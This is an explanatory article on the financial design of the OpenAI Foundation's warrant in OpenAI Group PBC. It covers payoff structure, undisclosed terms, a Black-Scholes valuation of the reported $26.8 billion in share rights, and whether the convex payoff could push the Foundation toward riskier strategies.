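# The OpenAI Foundation's warrant and its incentives for risk, speed and restraint

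## What is the OpenAI Foundation's warrant, and when does it pay?

The OpenAI Foundation ("the Foundation") is the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, benefits all of humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to fund research and deployment. That subsidiary is now OpenAI Group PBC ("the company"), which builds and sells the models. A PBC, or public benefit corporation, has ordinary shareholders but must also advance a stated public purpose.

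The present arrangement dates from 28 October 2025, when OpenAI completed a recapitalization, which exchanged one kind of ownership claim for another. Investors had previously held rights to a share of profits up to a cap, with anything above the cap going to the nonprofit. Investors and the Foundation now both hold ordinary shares with no limit on returns. According to OpenAI's web page *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% at closing, worth approximately $130 billion, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and current and former employees and investors held the remaining 47%. The value of the Foundation's stake implies that the whole company was worth about $500 billion.

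The Foundation nearly ended up with much less. OpenAI's first proposal, in December 2024, would have made the nonprofit a separate charity with no control over the business, and press reports the following month put its likely stake at around $30 billion. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), written by advocates who had opposed the plan, credits the change to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states. They obtained 20 concessions before agreeing not to object. The Foundation kept the power to appoint the company's directors, and its board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) can halt the release of a model.

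The Foundation also received a warrant. In *Built to benefit everyone*, which announced the deal, OpenAI's board chair Bret Taylor (2025) described the warrant as additional ownership that the Foundation gains when the company reaches "a valuation milestone". According to OpenAI's page, the milestone is a share price more than ten times higher after fifteen years.

So the body that can stop a model release also owns a contract that is worthless unless the company's shares do extraordinarily well. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the SSC toward speed when the public would be better off with caution. Whether this concern is sound depends first on how much the contract pays at each share price and when that price is measured, which the word "milestone" leaves unclear.

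### Shares, options and warrants

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. If a company has 1,000 shares and is worth $1,000, each share is worth $1, and someone with 260 of them owns 26%. The value of that holding rises and falls in proportion to the share price.

A call option is the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price, called the strike price. The date on which the option pays or lapses is its expiration. Suppose a painting sells for $1,000 today, and a collector holds the right to buy it for $10,000 on a particular day fifteen years from now. If the painting is worth $9,000 on that day, the collector lets the right lapse. If it is worth $11,000, the collector buys it, resells it and makes $1,000. If it is worth $20,000, the collector makes $10,000.

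Suppose the canvas is worth exactly $10,000 shortly before the date. If it gains $2,000, the owner and the option holder are both $2,000 better off. If it loses $2,000, the owner is $2,000 poorer, but the option holder loses nothing, because the option would have paid nothing at $10,000 and still pays nothing at $8,000. The option's payoff is convex, meaning that it gains more from a rise in the price than it loses from an equal fall. The whole argument that options encourage risk rests on this convexity. A coin flip between $8,000 and $12,000 leaves the owner no better off on average, but it is worth an average of $1,000 to the option holder.

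A warrant is a contract in which a company gives the holder the right to receive its shares in the future on set terms. It usually works like a call option, except that the company creates new shares when the holder exercises it, whereas an ordinary call option between outsiders involves only existing shares. Existing shareholders therefore bear the cost, because each then owns a slightly smaller fraction of the company.

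### OpenAI's description and the payoff formula

OpenAI has published only a few sentences about the warrant's terms. The Foundation will receive "significant additional equity" if the share price "increases greater than tenfold after 15 years". OpenAI describes a warrant as the right to buy shares at a set price. It says the milestone here is a share price above a set price, and that the Foundation receives more equity the further the share price exceeds that set price at expiration.

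OpenAI doesn't explicitly say that the "set price" is ten times the starting price, but the statements are hard to reconcile otherwise. If it is, the warrant is a call option with a strike price of about ten times the October 2025 share price, expiring in 2040.

The payoff follows in a few steps. Let N be the number of shares the warrant covers, K the strike price and P the share price at expiration. If P is at or below K, the Foundation receives nothing. If P is above K, the Foundation could in principle pay N × K dollars and receive N shares worth N × P dollars, for a gain of

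N(P − K).

A cash purchase would be awkward, though. If the warrant covered just 1% of the shares that existed at closing (about $5 billion worth), buying them at ten times the price would cost the Foundation some $50 billion. The usual solution is for the company to keep back enough shares to cover the purchase price and hand over the rest. At a price of P, covering N × K dollars takes NK/P shares, which leaves

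N − NK/P = N(1 − K/P) shares.

Multiplying by P gives N(P − K) again, so the two methods have the same value. The Foundation always receives N shares if it buys with cash, but with settlement in shares, the number it receives grows as the price rises. OpenAI ties a larger amount of equity to a higher price, so a call option settled in shares fits its account better than one that the Foundation exercises with cash.

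Suppose a company has 1,000 shares that start at $1 each. The Foundation owns 260 of them, and its warrant covers 100 more at a strike price of $10. The 100 is invented because OpenAI has not published the real number. P is the share price after the new shares are issued.

| Share price at expiration | Warrant payoff | New shares the Foundation receives | Value of its original 260 shares |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
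| $9 | $0 | 0 | $2,340 |
| $11 | $100 | 9.1 | $2,860 |
| $20 | $1,000 | 50 | $5,200 |

The warrant would expire worthless even if the share price rose to nine times its starting level. When the share price rises from $11 to $20, a factor of 1.8, the warrant payoff rises tenfold. The number of new shares grows more slowly than the payoff, from about 9 to 50, and stays below 100 however high the price goes.

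Existing shareholders, including the Foundation itself, fund the warrant's payoff through dilution. Suppose the company is worth $20,000 at expiration, or $20 for each of the 1,000 old shares. Once the new shares exist, the price settles at (20,000 + 100 × 10) / (1,000 + 100), which is about $19.09. The Foundation receives 47.6 new shares worth $909, and every old share loses 91 cents. Because the Foundation owns 260 old shares, it loses about $236 on them and comes out $673 ahead. In general, a warrant holder with 26% of the old shares keeps 74% of the warrant's face payoff, which the other shareholders supply. OpenAI can correctly claim that the warrant dilutes nobody today, because any dilution would come in 2040.

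Two other contracts would fit OpenAI's brief description. The Foundation might receive fixed blocks of shares, one at ten times the starting price, another at twelve times and so on, which would also give it more equity at higher prices. Or its purchase price could be lower than the price that activates the right. With a purchase price of $5 and an activation price of $10, the payoff would jump from zero to $500 as the share price crossed $10, then climb as before. The plain call option is the simplest reading, and OpenAI refers to a single set price throughout, but ruling out the others would require seeing the contract itself.

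### A slope or a cliff

The call option's payoff starts from zero when the share price reaches ten times its starting level, and grows as the price rises further. Taylor's phrase about a milestone instead suggests a fixed block of shares that arrives in full at that price. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*, an independent summary of the deal, likewise repeats OpenAI's wording about additional shares "if it hits a valuation milestone".

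For a fair comparison, give the Foundation in the example a cliff of 50 shares, so that both contracts pay the same at $20.

| Share price at expiration | Call option on 100 shares | Cliff of 50 shares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $9.90 | $0 | $0 |
| $10.10 | $10 | $505 |
| $20 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| $30 | $2,000 | $1,500 |

The two contracts' incentives would differ most between share prices of $9.90 and $10.10. Suppose the price is $9.50 a few months before expiration, and the company can take a gamble that leads with equal chances to $8.50 or $10.10. The average outcome is $9.30, so the Foundation would lose an average of $52 on its 260 shares. With the cliff, it would also gain an even chance of $505, worth about $252 on average, and so come out some $200 ahead by backing a project that destroys value. With the call option, it would gain only an even chance of $5 and would lose money on average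 by agreeing.

Just above the threshold, the pressure reverses. Suppose the share price is $10.20 and the company is considering a project that would move it to $9.80 or $10.80 with equal probability. The average is $10.30, so the project is good for shareholders. A Foundation with the cliff would refuse it, because its warrant pays $510 at the current price and the project would replace that with an even chance of $540 or nothing. The average loss on the warrant is $240, against an average gain of $26 on its ordinary shares. A Foundation with the call option would accept, because its warrant would go from $20 to an even chance of $80 or nothing, so it would gain on average on both the warrant and its shares.

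A cliff would make its holder reckless just below the line and timid just above it. The call option does neither. Its effect near the line is milder and never discourages risk, because a wider spread of outcomes around the same average never lowers the value of the warrant, taken alone, and usually raises it. Far above the line, the option also rewards growth more than the cliff does. In the example, each extra dollar on the share price adds $100 to the option and $50 to the cliff. If OpenAI's fuller description is accurate, there is much less reason to worry about a desperate gamble in 2039 to push the price over a threshold. The concern that the warrant creates a standing preference for extreme success remains, and it applies in every year of the contract.

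### Tenfold in share price, not in total valuation

A price that rises tenfold in fifteen years grows at a compound rate of about 16.6% a year. Small differences in that rate have large effects. At 15% a year, the price reaches 8.1 times its starting level, and the warrant pays nothing. At 20%, it reaches 15.4 times its starting level, and the Foundation receives about 35% of the shares the warrant covers.

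This growth has to come from the price of a single share. The company's total valuation is the share price times the number of shares, so it also rises when the company sells new shares for cash. *An Eye on OpenAI* (Rolfes, 2026), an analyst note from the research firm PitchBook, gives a valuation of $852 billion and describes a recent funding round of $122 billion. That valuation is 70% higher than the figure of about $500 billion at the recapitalization, but it includes the new investors' $122 billion. The older shares accounted for about $730 billion, up 46%, and the rise per share would be smaller still if the company had issued other shares in between.

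Not For Private Gain (2026), in a follow-up report published in September, puts the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion, which also fits a 46% rise better than a 70% rise. From the original $130 billion, a 46% rise gives $190 billion and a 70% rise gives $221 billion. Even after a 46% rise, the share price would have to increase almost sevenfold before the warrant was worth exercising.

The company will probably keep issuing shares, since it has to finance an enormous expansion of computing capacity. If the number of shares grew by 3% a year for fifteen years, it would end up 56% higher, and a tenfold share price would then correspond to a valuation of about $7.8 trillion instead of $5 trillion. The company's valuation could therefore grow tenfold and pass $5 trillion while the Foundation's warrant remained worthless.

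OpenAI describes the test inconsistently. Its page uses "valuation milestone" in one sentence and "share price" in the next, and Taylor's announcement mentions only a valuation milestone. The share-price version is the better guide because it is more specific and appears again in the explanation of how the warrant works. It is also the better design. If total valuation were the test, each fundraising round would move the Foundation closer to the milestone even if existing shareholders gained nothing, because selling new shares at a fair price raises the company's valuation but not its share price. The Foundation would then have a reason to favor selling as many shares as possible.

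### "After" fifteen years or "within" them

Critics and OpenAI also describe the date differently. OpenAI refers to the share price "after 15 years" and "at expiration (15 years)", while Not For Private Gain, in its 2025 statement, describes a tenfold increase "within 15 years" and "over the next 15 years". These wordings describe different contracts, because the share price could rise tenfold within 15 years and fall back before expiration.

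Under OpenAI's version, only the share price in 2040 counts. Traders call this a European option, meaning the holder can use it only on the expiration date. If the share price in the example reached $12 in 2033 and then fell to $6 by 2040, the Foundation would receive nothing. Under the other version, the price would only have to cross the threshold at some point. The Foundation could collect $200 in 2033 and keep it despite the later fall.

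With an early trigger, the highest price along the way would matter instead of the final one, so the Foundation would gain from a short-lived boom even if the company's value later collapsed. It would also receive its shares sooner if the price climbed sooner, which would make earlier growth more valuable. Neither is true if the warrant is European. A company that reaches ten times its starting price in 2032 and stays there would earn the Foundation no more from the warrant by 2040 than one that gets there in the last month. Delaying a model release by half a year would not reduce the warrant's payoff if the share price has caught up by 2040.

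Not For Private Gain explicitly bases its worry about speed on the trigger, which it describes as a tenfold increase within fifteen years. If OpenAI's description is right, that argument loses its most direct support and would need a less direct one, such as the claim that a slower company will still be behind in 2040. OpenAI's wording deserves more weight because OpenAI is a party to the contract and has twice described the expiration date in consistent terms. Still, a web page summarizing a contract does not bind anyone the way the contract does.

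### What OpenAI has not disclosed

The largest gap is N, the number of shares the warrant covers, because every dollar figure above scales with it. If the warrant in the example covered 50 shares instead of 100, and the company were worth $20,000 at expiration, the Foundation would receive about 24 new shares. If it covered 200, the Foundation would receive about 91. Added to the Foundation's 260 existing shares, the first would be a modest bonus and the second an increase of about a third. Observers noticed the omission at once. Transformer remarked that OpenAI "conspicuously" had not published the number, and Zvi Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Moves To Complete Potentially The Largest Theft In Human History* that nobody outside knew what "significant" additional equity meant. Rolfes complains that investors cannot model how far the warrant will dilute them.

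OpenAI has not published the exact strike price either. The natural base for "tenfold" is the share price implied by the $500 billion valuation at closing, but OpenAI gives no price per share.

The warrant's payoff also depends on whether the strike moves when the company changes its share structure. Contracts almost always adjust for a share split, such as one share becoming ten smaller ones, but adjustments for other events are negotiated. A current example of such an event is OpenAI's proposal that several AI companies each give the US government a 5% equity stake. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has not clarified whether its part would come from new shares or from existing ones, which could include the Foundation's. If the company issued new shares for nothing until the government held 5%, each old share would lose 5% of its value, and a price on course for exactly ten times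 its starting level would end at nine and a half times. With a fixed strike, the Foundation would lose the warrant's payoff as well as part of the value of its ordinary stake.

Dividends raise the same issue. When a company pays cash to shareholders, its share price falls by about the amount it pays. If the price is $10.50 just before expiration and the company pays a $1 dividend, shareholders are no worse off, since they have a share worth $9.50 and a dollar in cash. But the warrant drops from $50 to nothing. Unless the contract compensates for dividends, the Foundation has a financial reason to want the company to reinvest its profits or use them to buy back shares at the market price, which leaves the share price unchanged. Because the Foundation has a say over who runs the company, this incentive can influence strategy, and it would exist even if the threshold weren't tenfold.

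If OpenAI were taken over or merged before 2040, the deal would have to settle whether the warrant lapses, carries over to the buyer's shares, or pays out early. The agreements with the attorneys general require the Foundation's written approval before the company sells or merges material assets, so the Foundation would be voting on a deal that could either wipe out its warrant or cash it in. A public offering raises a milder problem, because new investors may press the company to simplify or buy out a claim whose size they cannot see.

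Finally, OpenAI has not disclosed whether the Foundation may sell the warrant or hedge it with a trade that gains when the warrant loses value. If the Foundation can sell, it could exchange the incentive for cash, and an outside investor would own the bet on 2040. If it must keep the warrant unhedged, the incentive stays where critics say it is, with the organization that appoints the directors and runs the SSC. Of all the missing terms, this one bears most directly on whether the warrant can influence safety decisions, and it has attracted the least comment.

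Public documents since October 2025 have filled few of these gaps. Not For Private Gain went through the agreements with the attorneys general provision by provision in September 2026 and lists none that sets the warrant's terms. A stock market listing would normally reveal more, because a company has to file a prospectus, the S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had filed one, but Fortune (2026) reported that the filing was confidential, so the public cannot read it, and that the company had not decided on timing. Rolfes, writing shortly before the announcement, expected the eventual public version to leave out the warrant's share count. That may be too pessimistic, since buyers of shares have an interest in knowing how many new ones the company has promised to someone else.

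Under another of the concessions, the company must publish a yearly report on progress toward its mission. As of September 2026, it had not published the first, which was due in late October. Not For Private Gain asked for the report to cover eight topics, which concern oversight and control and do not include the terms of the warrant.

The most informative disclosure so far comes from the Foundation's tax filing for 2025. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a New York Times report on the filing, which says that the Foundation held rights to about $26.8 billion in OpenAI shares at the end of that year, apart from its 26% stake. Those rights are very probably the warrant. If so, the Foundation's accountants gave it substantial value. We can't infer N from the figure, because $26.8 billion could reflect either a great many shares with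 a slim chance of paying or far fewer shares with a good one.

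## How much is the warrant worth beside the Foundation's shares?

The $26.8 billion figure comes from the Foundation's Form 990 for 2025, the yearly return that American charities file with the tax authorities. The New York Times obtained the form and described it on 1 December 2026. According to the passages that Slashdot quotes, the Foundation held about $140.2 billion of equity in the company and $26.8 billion in rights to shares on 31 December 2025, for a total of $167 billion. The rights made up 16% of that total, or 19 cents for each dollar of ordinary shares.

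The equity figure is higher than the $130 billion OpenAI gave for the same stake two months earlier. The gap is too large to come from rounding, since even 26.5% of $500 billion is only $132.5 billion. The Foundation's accountants probably used a share price 6% to 8% above the one at the recapitalization.

### Is the $26.8 billion the warrant?

The rights listed in the Foundation's filing are very probably the warrant, though the Times and EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) call them only "rights". The best evidence is that the filing matches what OpenAI has announced. OpenAI describes a 26% stake and a warrant on top of it, and the filing has one entry for equity and another for rights that the 26% leaves out. A Chinese report on the filing, 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), does say that the $167 billion includes warrants,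 but its writer may have made the same inference.

OpenAI's accounts offer some support for the $26.8 billion valuation. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* gives figures from audited statements that the Financial Times independently verified, according to Quartz (2026). They include a loss of $41.55 billion from changes in the fair value of "convertible interests and warrant liability". A warrant liability is the issuer's estimate of what it owes a warrant holder, so OpenAI carries at least one warrant on its books at an estimated market value, and the Foundation's is the obvious candidate. But Zitron doesn't identify the holder, and the loss also covers other instruments, so it can't confirm that valuation.

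A second uncertainty matters more for the arithmetic. "Rights to about $26.8 billion in OpenAI shares" could mean that the rights are worth $26.8 billion, or that they cover shares worth $26.8 billion today. In the second case the rights are worth much less, because the Foundation can't collect those shares unless the price rises tenfold. The Times added the figure to the equity to reach the Foundation's total assets, which makes sense only if $26.8 billion is the value of the rights, since an accountant would have no good reason to book a distant, conditional claim at the full price of the shares. The calculations below therefore use $26.8 billion as the warrant's value, with the other reading discussed where it changes the result.

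### The Black-Scholes formula

At the end of 2025 the share price was far below the strike, so the warrant would have paid nothing if it had come due that day. Its value came entirely from how high the share price might rise by 2040. The standard way to price such a claim is a formula that the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973.

Their argument starts with a trader who has sold a call option. The trader can guard against a rise in the share price by owning some of the shares, and can adjust the number as the price moves. If the adjustments are continuous, gains on the shares cancel losses on the option, and the combined position carries no risk. A riskless position has to earn the same interest as a safe government bond, since otherwise traders could make unlimited free money. Only one option price satisfies that condition:

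C = S·Φ(d₁) − K·e^(−rT)·Φ(d₂)

where

d₁ = [ln(S/K) + (r + σ²/2)T] / (σ√T)

d₂ = d₁ − σ√T

C is today's value of an option on one share, S is today's share price, K is the strike price, T is the number of years to expiration, and r is the safe interest rate. The volatility, σ, is how widely the share price is expected to vary, as a yearly percentage. Φ(x) is the probability that a random draw from the standard bell curve falls below x.

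Multiplying by e^(−rT) converts future money into today's money. At 4.5% interest, $10 due in fifteen years is worth $5.09 today. Φ(d₂) is the model's probability that the share price finishes above the strike price K, so K·e^(−rT)·Φ(d₂) is today's value of paying the strike price only in those cases. S·Φ(d₁) is today's value of the share received in the same cases. The option's value is S·Φ(d₁) minus K·e^(−rT)·Φ(d₂).

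For the warrant, set the starting share price at $1, the strike at $10, the term at fifteen years and the interest rate at 4.5%, and assume no dividends and a volatility of 50%. Then ln(1/10) is −2.30, and (0.045 + 0.125) × 15 is 2.55, which leaves 0.25 on top. The divisor, 0.5 × √15, is 1.94. So d₁ is 0.13 and d₂ is −1.81. The bell curve gives 0.551 for d₁ and 0.0352 for d₂, and the option's value is

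0.551 − 5.09 × 0.0352 = 0.37.

A right to buy a $1 share for $10 in fifteen years is worth 37 cents.

### How many shares $26.8 billion implies

The same calculation works in reverse. If one warrant share is worth 37% of an ordinary share and the whole warrant is worth $26.8 billion, the warrant covers shares worth 26.8 / 0.37, or about $72 billion at the price used. The result depends heavily on volatility, which nobody can observe for an unlisted company.

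| Volatility | Value of one warrant share, if an ordinary share is worth $1 | Model's chance of a payout | Value of the shares the warrant covers | As a percentage of the $500 billion company |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | $0.22 | 3.4% | $123 billion | 25% |
| 50% | $0.37 | 3.5% | $72 billion | 14% |
| 60% | $0.52 | 3.1% | $52 billion | 10% |

With the higher year-end share price and the slightly shorter time left, the middle row barely changes, to $71 billion. A volatility much below 40% looks implausible, because at 30% a warrant share is worth less than 9 cents and the warrant would have to cover about $315 billion of shares, or 63% of the company.

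For the thousand-share company in the earlier examples, the warrant would cover between 103 and 246 shares, so the invented figure of 100 is near the low end of that range. If the share price reached twenty times its starting level and the company issued no other shares, the Foundation's stake would rise from 26% to between 30% and 34%.

That helps explain the claim on OpenAI's page that the stake and the warrant together position the Foundation to be the "single largest long-term beneficiary" of the company's success. Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% is slightly larger than the Foundation's 26%. With a warrant of the implied size, the Foundation would own more shares than Microsoft once the price passed about eleven times its starting level, assuming neither had bought or sold any. Below ten times, Microsoft would still have more. The claim also holds at today's values, but only if the warrant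 is counted at $26.8 billion, although it has not paid out anything yet.

The results are smaller if the $26.8 billion is the price of the shares the warrant covers. The warrant would then cover about 5% of the company and be worth between $6 billion and $14 billion.

### Why a long shot is worth so much

The model values the warrant at 37 cents on the dollar, despite its small chance of paying, because the payoffs are very large when they come. At 50% volatility, the share price finishes above $10 in 3.5% of cases, but the average price in those cases is about $31, which leaves an average payoff of about $20.70. Multiplying that by 3.5% gives 73 cents, and discounting over fifteen years gives 37 cents.

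Fifteen years of high volatility produces a very lopsided spread of possible prices. Under the same assumptions, a share worth $1 today has an average final price of $1.96 but a median of only 30 cents, because a few very large gains pull up the average. The 3.5% of cases in which the price rises more than tenfold account for 55 cents of the share's value today, and the warrant's value comes from those same cases.

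This also explains why the warrant's value more than doubles in the table while the chance of a payout hardly changes. Higher volatility lengthens the upper tail but lowers the median, and around these numbers the two effects on the probability roughly cancel. The value rises because the payouts are larger when they happen.

The 3% assumes that every asset earns the safe interest rate on average, so it isn't a forecast. The formula needs no estimate of how fast the share will really grow, because Black and Scholes's trader removes all risk by trading. Real investors expect more from a risky share. If they expect the company's shares to return 10% a year on average, with the same 50% volatility, the chance of finishing above the strike is about 8%. At 15% a year it is about 14%.

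A more optimistic growth forecast doesn't raise the warrant's value relative to the share, because the share price already reflects the growth investors expect. The $26.8 billion figure is therefore compatible with quite different views of the company's prospects. It isn't evidence that the Foundation expects a tenfold rise, and the 3% doesn't show that the warrant is unimportant.

### Delta: the warrant as extra shares

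To compare the warrant with the Foundation's ordinary shares, we need to know how much each gains or loses as the share price moves. An option's delta is the change in its value when the share price changes by one dollar. An ordinary share has a delta of 1. In the Black-Scholes formula, an option's delta is Φ(d₁), which we calculated above.

| Volatility | Delta | Shares with the same sensitivity to small price changes | As a percentage of the Foundation's $140.2 billion in ordinary shares |
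| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | 0.39 | $48 billion | 34% |
| 50% | 0.55 | $40 billion | 28% |
| 60% | 0.68 | $35 billion | 25% |

When the share price rises by 10%, the Foundation gains about $14 billion on its ordinary shares and a further $3.5 billion to $4.8 billion on the warrant. It loses similar amounts when the price falls by 10%. For changes of that size, the Foundation gains or loses about as much as a shareholder with 33% to 35% of the company would, although its ordinary shares make up only 26%.

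The implied number of shares varies by a factor of 2.4 between 40% and 60% volatility, but the added exposure varies only from 25% to 34%, because a volatility that implies more shares also implies a lower delta for each. The alternative reading of the filing makes a bigger difference. If the warrant covers only $26.8 billion of shares, it adds between 7% and 13%.

Because the warrant's payoff is convex, its delta changes as the share price moves. At 50% volatility, a 50% rise in the share price would add about $21 billion to the warrant's value, and a 50% fall would take away about $18 billion. The Foundation's ordinary shares would gain or lose $70 billion. The warrant therefore gains more from a large rise than it loses from an equal fall, but the difference is modest with fifteen years to run. For now, the warrant mostly works like additional shares, which increase both the Foundation's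 potential gains and its potential losses.

### Where the method is weakest

The formula requires a single volatility for all fifteen years. A company that is unprofitable and growing quickly today may be a mature business by 2035, with a much steadier share price. The warrant's value depends roughly on the average volatility over the whole term, so a share whose volatility starts at 70% and settles at 30% could still fit the middle row. But the formula also assumes that prices move in many small steps. A frontier AI company's value might jump after a breakthrough, a catastrophe or a new law, and the trader would have no time to adjust. If the company will either dominate the economy or fail, with little in between, the true chance of a tenfold rise could be well above or below what a bell curve implies.

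A more basic problem is that the shares are unlisted. The formula assumes that someone can buy and sell them freely, which the Foundation can't do. It gives the price at which a trader who could do so would be indifferent between buying and selling the warrant. That may be far from what the warrant is worth to a charity whose assets nearly all depend on one company. Accountants often mark down assets that are hard to sell. If the Foundation's accountants took 20% off, the model value before the discount would be $33.5 billion, and at 50% volatility the warrant would cover $90 billion of shares instead of $72 billion.

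Dividends could also lower the warrant's value. If the company paid out 1% of its share price every year and the warrant's terms offered no compensation, one warrant share would be worth about 30 cents instead of 37. OpenAI hasn't disclosed terms such as the strike price and the treatment of later share issues, and neither Slashdot's extract nor EconoTimes explains how the accountants chose their inputs. The table of implied share counts is best read as a range of consistent possibilities. Knowing the actual number of shares would be enough to identify the right one and the volatility the accountants used.

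### The distance to the strike in December 2026

The filing only covers the period to the end of 2025, and the share price has risen a good deal since. Each step below goes from the company's value just after one funding round to its value just before the next, which keeps new investment out of the estimate.

The starting point is fairly firm because it comes from a real trade weeks before the recapitalization. *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk's SpaceX* (Ghaffary, 2025) reported that current and former employees sold about $6.6 billion of stock to outside investors in early October 2025, at a valuation of $500 billion. The sale brought no new money into the company. The spring 2026 round, which ended at a valuation of $852 billion, put the share price at 1.46 times the October level. That implies a value of $730 billion for the company before the new money, the same figure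 Stocktwits gives.

The company has since started another round. Reuters (2026), in *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says*, reported on 7 November that the company had closed an initial $11 billion. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*, reported that up to $9 billion more could follow. Reuters doesn't specify whether the $1.25 trillion includes the new money, but the round is small enough that this makes little difference. The share price rose by a factor of 1,250 / 852, or 1.47, if the valuation excludes the money, and by 1.44 if it includes a full $20 billion. Multiplying either factor by the earlier 1.46 puts the price at about 2.1 times its October 2025 level.

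Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports that $35 billion of Amazon's $50 billion investment depends on OpenAI going public or reaching a technological milestone. If neither has happened, and the new valuation leaves out the shares Amazon has yet to receive, the multiple is closer to 2.2. Issuing new shares to employees would lower the multiple by about 1% for every 1% added to the share count.

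At 2.1 times the starting price, the shares need to rise another 4.8-fold by October 2040 to reach the strike. That takes growth of about 12% a year for fourteen years, down from 16.6% a year when the Foundation received the warrant a year earlier. Investors in risky companies commonly hope for returns of 12% or more, so reaching the strike no longer requires exceptional growth.

The warrant's value has risen faster than the share price. With the shares at 2.1, fourteen years left and the number of warrant shares the filing implies, the formula now gives $60–85 billion, two to three times the reported figure. The Foundation's ordinary shares would be worth about $270 billion if it has sold none. The modelled chance of a payout has doubled to 6–8%, and the warrant now adds roughly 30–50% to the Foundation's exposure to the share price, compared with 25–34% before.

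Public discussion of the Foundation's wealth has mostly ignored the warrant. In May 2026, OpenAI's attorney Sarah Eddy told the jury in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that the Foundation had "roughly $200 billion in assets", according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk*. At the spring share price, the ordinary stake alone was worth about $190 billion, and the model would add $40 billion or more for the warrant.

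The November price is less secure than the spring one. Reuters reports that OpenAI first sought up to $30 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and Pritchard (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round*, wrote on 2 December that the rest of the money was still outstanding. If the remaining investors insisted on the spring price, the shares would be back at 1.46 times their starting level and again need to rise almost sevenfold. According to Deutscher, the company plans to list its shares in 2027. Daily trading would then provide an observable share price for valuing the warrant and, after a year or so, a measured volatility.

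## Does the warrant make riskier strategies worth more to the Foundation?

For small moves in the share price, the warrant works much like extra shares. A holder of plain shares has a financial reason to want a more valuable company but not a riskier one. A convex payoff like the warrant's can give its holder a reason to want more risk. Economists explained why in the 1970s for companies with debt. The owners could profit from a riskier strategy because they kept the gains while their lenders bore part of the losses, which is known as risk-shifting.

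The argument starts from Black and Scholes's claim, in *The Pricing of Options and Corporate Liabilities* (1973), that the shares of an indebted company are themselves an option. Suppose a company owes its lenders $5,000, due in ten years. If the company is worth $8,000 on that date, the shareholders repay the loan and keep $3,000. If it is worth $4,000, they hand the company over and owe nothing more. In effect, the lenders own the company and the shareholders hold a call option to buy it back for $5,000. Robert Merton, who built a method for pricing corporate debt on this idea in 1974, describes holding the shares and holding the call option as mathematically the same in an interview for CFA Magazine's *Model Mind* (2004).

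Merton also proved in 1973 that making an asset riskier without changing its average outcome does not lower the value of an option on it. Shareholders in an indebted company therefore tend to gain from risk. If the company's total value does not rise, their gain has to come from the lenders. *The option pricing model and the risk factor of stock* (Galai and Masulis, 1976) uses the option formula to show how unexpected changes in a company's assets can affect its shares and debt differently.

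Jensen and Meckling (1976) asked what an owner would do with this opportunity. Nobody, they argued, would lend $100 million to a business whose owner had put in $10,000, because the owner would pick projects with enormous payoffs and tiny chances of success. They compared it to playing poker with borrowed money. An owner might even choose a project that makes the company less valuable. If project 1 is safe and project 2 is risky, the shareholders' gain from switching to project 2 is

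S₂ − S₁ = (B₁ − B₂) − (V₁ − V₂),

where S is the value of the shares, B the value of the debt and V the value of the whole company. The first bracket is what the lenders lose, and the second is the value that the switch destroys. The owner gains whenever the lenders' loss is bigger than the destruction.

### The other shareholders in the lenders' place

The argument carries over to the Foundation if its claim is convex, if someone else supplies the extra gain, and if the Foundation can influence how much risk the company takes. The warrant's payoff formula makes the claim convex. The Foundation can influence risk because it appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time. Its control is also hard to dilute, because the memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the Foundation's approval to create new shares with a vote on directors,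 except in acquisitions.

The remaining condition concerns who bears the cost of the Foundation's warrant. If the warrant pays out, Microsoft, employees and investors own a smaller share of OpenAI, while lenders lose nothing.

The example company has 1,000 shares that start at $1 each, and the Foundation owns 260 of them. At 50% volatility, the Foundation's tax filing implies roughly one warrant share for every two of its ordinary shares, so the example warrant covers 130 shares, at a strike price of $10. The directors have two plans. Under the steady plan, the company is certain to be worth $6,000 in 2040, or $6 a share. Under the gamble, it has a 50% chance of being worth $12,000, or $12 a share before any new shares are issued, and a 50% chance of being worth nothing.

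| | Steady plan | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Gamble on average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole company | $6,000 | $12,000 | $0 | $6,000 |
| Foundation, if it had only its shares | $1,560 | $3,120 | $0 | $1,560 |
| Foundation, with shares and warrant | $1,560 | $3,290 | $0 | $1,645 |
| Other shareholders, with the warrant in place | $4,440 | $8,710 | $0 | $4,355 |

With shares alone, the Foundation has no reason to prefer either plan. With the warrant, the gamble is worth $85 more to it than the other plan, a gain of 5.5%, and the other shareholders are $85 worse off on average.

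The table allows for dilution. Schulz and Trautmann (1994) cite a rule from 1978 that a warrant is worth 1/(1 + λ) times as much as the same option on an identical company without warrants, where λ is the number of new shares per existing share. Here λ is 0.13, so the warrant pays 130 × ($12 − $10) / 1.13, or $230, if the gamble succeeds. Dilution also takes $60 off the value of the Foundation's own 260 shares, so its net gain from the warrant is $170.

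If the gamble's chance of success falls from 50% to 48%, it becomes a bad one. The company's average value drops to $5,760, which is $240 less than under the steady plan. On average, the other shareholders lose $259 but the Foundation still gains $19, which matches Jensen and Meckling's equation (259 − 240 = 19). The Foundation would stop favoring the gamble once the chance of success fell to 47.4%, when the company's average value would be 5.2% lower than under the steady plan.

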